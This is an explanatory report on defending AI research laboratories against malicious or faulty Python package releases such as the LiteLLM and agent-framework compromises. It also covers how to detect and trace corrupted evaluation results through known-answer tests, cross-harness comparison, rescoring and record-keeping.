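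It is harder to say whether Trusted Publishing would have stopped the agent-framework attack. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* reports that by 22 November Microsoft had still not explained how the attackers gained access. The security company StepSecurity found that someone had added a maintainer account to the project shortly before the uploads, but Cornelißen notes that no other source had confirmed this. If the attackers could add maintainers, removing one stolen token would not have been enough to stop them.

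Projects also need to revoke their old tokens when they adopt Trusted Publishing, or attackers can still use them, as happened with Ultralytics.

### Attestations

An attestation lets a user check where a package file came from. PEP 740, the Python standard for attestations, lets publishers attach to each file a signed statement identifying the repository and workflow that published it. Google's Open Source Security Team and the security company Trail of Bits worked on the system for about a year, according to Sigstore, the project that provides the signing technology. PyPI introduced the system in November 2024 and displays each file's attestations on a page for that file (PyPI, 2024).

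The interpretability library nnsight is one safety tool with this kind of provenance. For version 0.8.4, a researcher can check that a downloaded file came from the expected repository and workflow. This check does not show whether the code is correct, so a release with a silent error would have an equally valid attestation.

In March, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM without using the project's workflow, so they could not have produced an attestation from it. But LiteLLM had not yet adopted Trusted Publishing, and its earlier releases probably had no attestations either, so users would have had no reason to suspect a release without one.

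In October, the signature would have been valid because LiteLLM's real pipeline had built and signed the file. An attestation records which workflow published a file, and this workflow had been altered to use the attacker's code. Comparing the file with LiteLLM's public source code would have been more useful, since Park reports that the code tagged as version 1.107.0 on GitHub did not contain the malicious files.

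The malicious agent-framework releases came from Microsoft's legitimate PyPI project, but probably not from its normal release process. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026) lists several differences between version 1.26.1 and a genuine release. Microsoft's GitHub repository had no matching release. Microsoft normally publishes the package in two file formats, but the attackers uploaded only one. Genuine releases also come out with a version of agent-framework-core that has the same number, but the malicious one still required core version 1.26.0.

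An attestation would have helped distinguish releases published by Microsoft's release workflow from other uploads to its PyPI project. The attackers could publish to the project, but they could not have produced an attestation naming the workflow without controlling it. If Microsoft's earlier releases had attestations, a tool that required one could have rejected both malicious versions. A missing attestation is much less informative when a project has never published any, and in either case somebody has to check for it.

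### PyPI's quarantine

PyPI's staff cannot closely inspect everything the site hosts. Users create 700 to 800 new projects every day, so the staff rely partly on outside researchers who scan packages and report malware.

A cooldown depends on PyPI's quarantine, because waiting three days doesn't help if the malicious release is still available on the fourth. In both attacks on LiteLLM, PyPI took more than an hour to quarantine the release after the first report. Quarantining the Telnyx release took 1 hour 57 minutes, even though reports from trusted researchers triggered the quarantine automatically.

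PyPI acted much faster in November. It quarantined the first agent-framework release about 31 minutes after the upload and the second after about 8 minutes, according to Cornelißen. If Endor Labs did detect the first release within three minutes, most of those 31 minutes passed after a scanner had found the malware. At LiteLLM's March rate of about 780 malicious downloads a minute, a quarantine ten minutes earlier would have prevented about 7,800 downloads.

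Quarantine doesn't remove the malware from machines that already have it, and it doesn't necessarily lock out the attacker. The second agent-framework release appeared about two minutes after PyPI had quarantined the first.

### Fewer dependencies

A laboratory cannot receive a malicious release of a package it never installs. Microsoft divides its agent framework into several packages, and the one named agent-framework is mainly a convenience that installs the core package and the standard integrations. In the agent-framework attack, the attackers changed only this package, so anyone who had installed only agent-framework-core would have avoided both malicious versions. Microsoft recommends installing individual packages to keep the list of dependencies short.

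A simple calculation shows the possible benefit. Let q be the chance that a given dependency delivers a malicious release to a laboratory in a year, and n the number of dependencies. If the risks are equal and independent, the chance of receiving at least one is:

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If, for illustration, each dependency independently had a 0.1 percent chance of a bad release, the chance of at least one bad release would be 9.5 percent with 100 dependencies and 4.9 percent with 50. In practice the risks aren't equal, because attackers prefer packages with many users or access to valuable credentials. Removing LiteLLM from a machine that doesn't need it would probably reduce the risk more than removing several obscure text-formatting packages.

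The easiest way to reduce a safety tool's dependencies is to leave out optional extras. A researcher who uses lm-eval only to test a commercial model through its provider's API doesn't need the extra that installs PyTorch and Transformers. Replacing a shared package with the laboratory's own code is riskier, because fewer people will be looking for bugs in that code.

### Evaluations with less to steal

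A malicious package can steal only the credentials it can access. Aikido points out that the agent-framework malware had the same access as the affected build job. Running an evaluation on an ordinary work computer may expose keys for several model providers, along with passwords for cloud storage and code repositories, even though a test of one commercial model may need only one key. A laboratory can create a separate key for that test, set a spending limit on it and revoke it afterward.

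Deleting saved passwords isn't always enough on a cloud machine. Cloud providers can give a machine its own identity, which lets programs on it request access without a stored password. KBY Technologies says the agent-framework malware tried to exploit this feature of Microsoft's cloud. The laboratory therefore needs to limit the machine's permissions as well as remove unnecessary keys.

Restricting network access makes it harder for malware to send out stolen data. According to Read, the agent-framework malware sent everything to a single web address, with no fallback. A firewall that allowed connections only to the model provider would have blocked the transfer. Martin reports that after the October attack, LiteLLM advised anyone who had installed the bad version on an internet-connected computer to assume their credentials had been stolen.

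A laboratory's research determines how far it can restrict the network. An interpretability experiment on a downloaded model can often run offline, while a test of a commercial model needs a connection to the provider. Installing packages also requires a connection to PyPI or a local mirror, and some malware runs during installation. It is therefore safer to install the packages before putting any credentials on the machine, then restrict the network and add the key for the test.

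A harness's sandbox usually doesn't protect against a bad release, because the harness and its packages run outside the sandbox. Even on an offline machine with no credentials, a faulty or malicious package could change the score.

### How widely people use these measures

PyPI's estimate for the March LiteLLM attack implies that roughly 50 to 60 percent of installations had protection from a pin or some other limit on versions, though the estimate covers only one package.

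The situation may have improved somewhat by October. Wiz's count for version 1.107.0 works out to about 470 downloads a minute, compared with about 780 in March. Both attacks began around midday in Europe on a working day. More users may have pinned their versions after the first attack, but LiteLLM may also have lost users, and Wiz and PyPI may have counted downloads differently.

Whether publishers use attestations depends largely on defaults. Projects that publish from GitHub Actions, GitHub's build system, with Trusted Publishing and PyPI's standard publishing tool get them automatically. Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) explains that the tool has done this since version 1.11.0 and that making it the default was an important design goal. Most projects that already met these conditions didn't have to change anything. A project that still uploads with a permanent token gets neither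 protection automatically. LiteLLM and Telnyx both adopted Trusted Publishing only after attackers had compromised them.

Cooldowns spread more slowly because users have to turn them on. Paterson complains that each of Python's several package managers must add the feature, and every project must then configure it. Even a company that has decided to use cooldowns needs time to set them up everywhere, as OpenAI found in May 2026.

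## Finding corrupted results after installation

A laboratory that has installed a faulty package needs a way to notice that its results are wrong. Each available check tests only part of the calculation and still relies on some of the same software, so a result can pass one check and fail another.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it still relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Test with known answers | faults in extracting, grading and averaging answers | the prompts and the model's calculation |
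| Comparison with a reference program | faults in computing replies or activations | any package that both programs use |
| Rescoring saved replies with separate code | faults in grading and averaging | everything that produced the replies |
| Clean rerun with the same versions | altered files or leftover data on the first machine | every package in the lock file |
| Clean rerun with other versions | faults in only one of the versions | code that the versions have in common |

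### Tests with known answers

A known-answer test gives a program an input whose correct output the researcher already knows. To test a harness, the researcher can replace the model with a short script that always returns the reference answer, which should score 100 percent, and then with one that always returns a wrong answer, which should score zero. The test reveals more if the script also gives replies that are harder to grade, such as "1,000" when the reference is "1000", or a reply that mentions several other numbers before the right one. A person decides beforehand how the harness should grade each reply.

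Because the script takes the model's place, the test can't reveal a fault in PyTorch or vLLM. The script also ignores the prompt, so the researcher has to check the prompts separately. lm-eval includes a program that writes a task's prompts to a text file. It also has a `--check_integrity` option for verifying the test data, but EleutherAI's package page doesn't explain what it compares or what counts as a failure, so a pass is hard to interpret.

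The interpretability library nnterp runs simpler tests each time it loads a model. According to Dumas, it checks that each layer's output has the expected shape, that interventions change the model's output, and that skipping layers preserves causality. It also checks that attention probabilities, which determine how much each token draws on the others, add up to 1.

These checks rely on both nnsight and Transformers, and they don't compare the model's numbers with another program's. A model with the wrong sliding window, like Gemma 3 in vLLM, could still pass the attention check, because the probabilities add up to 1 whichever tokens the window includes. Dumas describes them only as sanity checks.

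### Comparison with a reference program

EleutherAI's script for comparing vLLM with Transformers tests the step where the model computes its replies. The package page doesn't give the script's tolerance for differences, so users have to know how large a difference should worry them.

One way to check a result is to compare it with one from a different library. In *cannot reproduce gsm8k score with vllm*, from February 2024, a user reported a score of 72.48 percent on the math test GSM8K with vLLM, while the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ran models with Transformers, listed 68.54 percent. The user had matched the leaderboard's batch size and the worked examples in its prompts. GSM8K has 1,319 questions, so the vLLM run got 956 right and the leaderboard run got 904, a difference of 52.

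McNemar's test looks only at questions that one run got right and the other got wrong. If *b* questions went one way and *c* the other, the test statistic is:

(b − c)² / (b + c)

Here, b − c is 52. If 200 questions had changed grade, the statistic would be 52² / 200 = 13.5, far above 3.84, the usual threshold for ruling out chance. It would fall below that threshold only if more than about 700 questions had changed. So chance is a poor explanation, but the test can't show which program was wrong. The user had also run code from a "main branch", so a newer version of the harness may have contributed to the gap.

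Hugging Face's staff didn't know the cause. They suggested running 20 items with Transformers and checking whether the replies and probabilities matched. NVIDIA's *Comparing Evaluation Runs* describes a tool that automates a similar comparison. The tool counts the problems whose grades changed, applies McNemar's test and returns pass, warn, block or inconclusive. The comparison means little unless both runs use the same benchmark, data, prompt template and number of repeats.

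Some numerical disagreement is normal, especially in 16-bit formats, as a reply in *Difference in Log Probabilities Between vLLM and HF Model in Identical Environment* points out. TransformerLens publishes limits for its own comparisons with Transformers, based on the largest difference between the two programs' outputs:

| Number format and attention method | Difference TransformerLens considers normal |
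|---|---|
| 32-bit, basic attention | usually below 0.00005, suspicious from 0.0001 |
| 32-bit, a faster attention method | below 0.0005 |
| bfloat16, basic attention | below 0.01 |

The bfloat16 limit is loose enough to hide a small bug, so TransformerLens recommends repeating the comparison with 64-bit numbers. A difference caused by rounding will shrink by about eight orders of magnitude, while one caused by a bug will stay about the same size.

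No single tolerance suits every model. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to only a few of its internal networks, and a tiny rounding difference can change which ones it uses. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that output differences for Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, had a standard deviation of about 0.002 in half precision.

The automated tests in TransformerLens use stricter default tolerances of 0.0001 for individual parts of a model (`transformer_lens.benchmarks.component_benchmark`) and 0.00001 for activations and gradients (`transformer_lens.benchmarks.utils`).

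These comparisons became less independent in April 2026. TransformerLens used to reimplement every model, but version 3.0 introduced a class that wraps the original Transformers model instead. Jonah Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, explains that any difference between the reimplementation and the original had been a potential source of bugs. Wrapping removes that source, but a match between the new class and Transformers now shows only that the wrapper hasn't distorted the model, and can't reveal an error in Transformers itself.

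TransformerLens still has a more independent check. According to its `transformer_lens.tools.model_registry.verify_models` module, the verification program compares the new class first with Transformers and then with HookedTransformer, the older reimplementation. A disagreement in the second comparison could reveal an error in Transformers' version of a model. Larson intends to remove HookedTransformer in the next major version, which would end the second comparison.

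### Rescoring and rerunning

If the harness has saved the model's replies, a researcher can grade them again with a separate program, without running the model again. In lm-eval, the option `--log_samples` saves the replies, and `--predict_only` collects them without grading them. The separate program should take the reference answers from the original dataset, since a fault in the harness could have put wrong ones in the log.

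Rescoring is independent only if the new code avoids the packages that graded the replies the first time. A new script that imports sacrebleu will repeat any error in sacrebleu. The saved data also limits which grading methods are possible. A researcher who has only the text of the replies can't apply the original MMLU method, which compares the probabilities of the four answer letters.

Rerunning the evaluation on a new machine or container set up from the recorded lock file tests more of the calculation. If the result changes, something on the first machine may have altered it, although results also vary somewhat when a model samples its output randomly. If the result stays the same, a package in the lock file could still be at fault, so a second rerun with different package versions is worthwhile.

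With the `--use_cache` option, lm-eval stores results and skips items it has already evaluated. A rerun with the old cache would return the old answers, so the researcher needs to start with an empty cache.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

If shared code can put the same error in two harnesses, an obvious remedy is to have different people write them. In one form of this idea, called N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the output that most of them agree on. Estimates of the benefit usually assume that the versions fail independently.

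In 1984, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently, and they published the full results in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, and had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million new tests and compared the outputs with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

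Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. But on 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed, about ten times the 126 or so such tests expected if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For instance, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can differ when a computer rounds the numbers. The programs also weren't completely separate, because Knight and Leveson had given every programmer the same function for comparing numbers with limited precision. The function worked as intended, but its limited precision contributed to the failures of the cosine comparison.

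The 200 acceptance tests had missed all 45 faults. One programmer had used the wrong position in a list, which made the program fail on 1,297 of the million tests. At that rate, 200 random tests had only a 23 percent chance of catching the fault. Known-answer tests of a scorer can miss rare faults in the same way, so deliberately choosing awkward answers is likely to work better than drawing a small random sample.

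The experiment covered one problem, and the programs had at most 1,004 lines, so the tenfold figure may not apply to evaluation harnesses. Knight and Leveson also counted two programs as failing together even if their wrong outputs differed. Users comparing two harnesses would at least notice a problem if the wrong scores differed. Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had described their work inaccurately.

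### Why separate authors make the same errors

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, offered an explanation before those results appeared: some inputs are harder than others, and programmers who work separately tend to fail on the hard ones. Let θ(x) be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on input x, and p the average of θ(x) over all inputs. The chance that one randomly chosen program fails is p. For two programs:

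P(both fail) = average of θ(x)² = p² + variance of θ(x)

The chance equals p², the value for independent failures, only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose, for illustration, that 90 percent of a model's replies are so clear that every scorer grades them correctly. The other 10 percent have unusual formats, and 30 percent of independently written scorers get each of those wrong:

One scorer is wrong: 0.10 × 0.30 = 3 percent

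Two scorers are both wrong: 0.10 × 0.30² = 0.9 percent

Two scorers are both wrong, if independent: 0.03² = 0.09 percent

Joint errors are ten times as common as independence would predict, even though the programmers never shared any code. Adding versions helps, but less than expected. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical examples, getting the chance of a wrong majority below one in a billion takes 17 programs, whereas independence would predict 5. If most programmers would get a particular input wrong, adding versions makes a wrong majority on that input more likely.

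A shared package adds to this problem. If both scorers use one that misreads 1 percent of replies, the chance that both are wrong on a given reply becomes:

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.009 ≈ 1.9 percent

That is about twice the rate for scorers that share no code. The package also gives both scorers the same wrong value, so comparing their outputs won't reveal the error.

Harness developers sometimes deliberately make their harnesses more alike. EleutherAI tries to follow other groups' procedures because people compare scores across papers even when EleutherAI advises against it. This makes scores more comparable, but it also makes an error in a shared procedure more likely to appear in several harnesses.

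*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to programmers who deliberately use different methods. Using different methods reduces joint failures and could, in theory, make them rarer than if the programs failed independently. A second scorer should therefore work differently from the first, for example by asking a model to grade replies that the first scorer matched as text. But different methods may measure different things, as the three MMLU programs did in 2023.

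Cost used to be a strong argument against writing several versions. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with the method again because language models make extra versions cheap. But two scorers written by the same language model may well contain the same mistakes, so a laboratory would do better to use different models as well as different methods.

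### What two matching scores are worth

Suppose one laboratory tests a translation model with lm-eval and its `hf` extra, and another uses Lighteval with the Accelerate backend. Both report a score of 31.4 on BLEU, a measure that compares a translation with reference translations. A reader who wants to know how much the second score adds can trace the packages at each stage:

| Stage | lm-eval | Lighteval | Separate code? |
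|---|---|---|---|
| Load the test items | datasets | datasets | no |
| Write the prompt | its own template | its own template | yes |
| Convert the prompt to tokens | Transformers | Transformers | no |
| Compute the translation | Transformers, PyTorch | Transformers, PyTorch | no |
| Calculate the score | sacrebleu | sacrebleu | no |

The match is good evidence that neither harness has made an unusual mistake in its own template or settings, but it is little evidence about the other stages. If the reader thinks the first score has a 3 percent chance of being wrong because of the shared packages and a 1 percent chance because of lm-eval's own code, the matching second score removes most of the 1 percent and leaves the 3 percent, so the total chance of an error falls only from about 4 percent to about 3.

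This assumes that both laboratories used the same package versions, which the reader can check if the laboratories published their lock files. If the versions differed, a fault that was new in one of them would probably have made the scores disagree, so matching scores would be stronger evidence that the results weren't corrupted.

A better check would be to rescore one laboratory's translations without sacrebleu and run some of the items with llama.cpp. This program has its own code for running models, and lm-eval supports it.

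### What to record with a result

Most of these checks can be done later only if the laboratory saves the right information at the time. The lock file records which Python packages the installer was supposed to install. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable inventory of the components in a piece of software, usually in a standard format such as SPDX or CycloneDX. An SBOM made from the finished environment can also include system libraries and manually added packages, although it may miss libraries bundled in a package's compiled files.

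If the evaluation ran in a container, the laboratory should record the image's digest, a checksum that identifies one image, not just a movable tag such as `latest`. The digest doesn't list the image's contents, so the laboratory also needs to keep the image or its SBOM.

The raw outputs should include the full prompts and replies, any probabilities the scorer used, and the grade of each item. The laboratory should keep a copy where the evaluation machine can't change it. It should also record both when it installed the packages and when it ran the test, because these can be weeks apart.

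Harnesses already save part of this. An lm-eval results file contains the settings, each task's version, the date and an identifier for the harness's code, but not a complete package list. *Inspect Evals*, the shared collection of tests for Inspect, gives each test a version such as 2-A. According to Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning*, the number goes up when a bug fix or a change to the scoring, data or prompts could make new results incomparable with old ones, and the letter changes when users have to run the test differently. Each new version also needs a changelog entry.

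Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* explains how to find and rerun the code for an earlier version of a task, which can help a laboratory check whether a correction changed its score. But the version covers only the task's own code, so a faulty release of numpy or vLLM could change the score while the version stayed at 2-A.

### Searching for affected results after an advisory

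The advisory for the March LiteLLM attack names two affected versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. Schaumann (2026) sent a copy, *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, to a security mailing list the next day. A laboratory checking whether it was affected would begin by searching its lock files, SBOMs, build logs and any saved container images for those versions. Some lm-eval users would have had LiteLLM installed, because the harness can use it to reach commercial models.

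If an environment has no package list, the installation time can narrow the search. The first malicious release appeared at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, and PyPI quarantined both malicious releases at about 13:11. An unpinned installation between those times is suspect. The advisory came out at 16:15, so a laboratory that checked only installations made after it would miss every affected one except any that used a cached copy.

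The next step is to list the results that came from each affected environment. A container image built at noon on 24 March might have remained in use until 2 April, which would make nine days of results suspect. According to the advisory, the malware could also leave behind a program that fetched further instructions. Uninstalling LiteLLM would not have removed that program, so later results from the same machine are suspect until somebody rebuilds the machine.

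The laboratory then has to work out which runs could have executed the malicious code. According to the advisory, the code ran when a program imported any part of LiteLLM, but in version 1.82.8 it ran whenever Python started. A laboratory that relied on the advisory alone could wrongly clear an evaluation that had 1.82.8 installed but never imported it. Laboratories should compare several accounts of an attack before clearing any results.

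The advisory tells users to replace their credentials and look for unexpected changes on affected machines, but it doesn't mention research results. Since the known LiteLLM malware stole credentials and nobody has reported an altered score, a laboratory could reasonably start by checking the results that influenced a decision to release a model. It should rerun those evaluations in a clean environment with new credentials and compare the new outputs item by item with a copy of the originals that the affected machine couldn't change.

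An accidental bug requires a different search, often without an advisory to start from. The faulty versions may go back years, but only results that used the faulty code need checking. If the bug was in the scorer, the laboratory only has to rescore the saved replies. If it was in the program that ran the model, the laboratory has to rerun the test. If it was in the training code, the laboratory may have to retrain the model before rerunning the test. When a score changes, the laboratory should tell everyone who relied on the old one, including any other laboratory that took it as confirmation of its own result.
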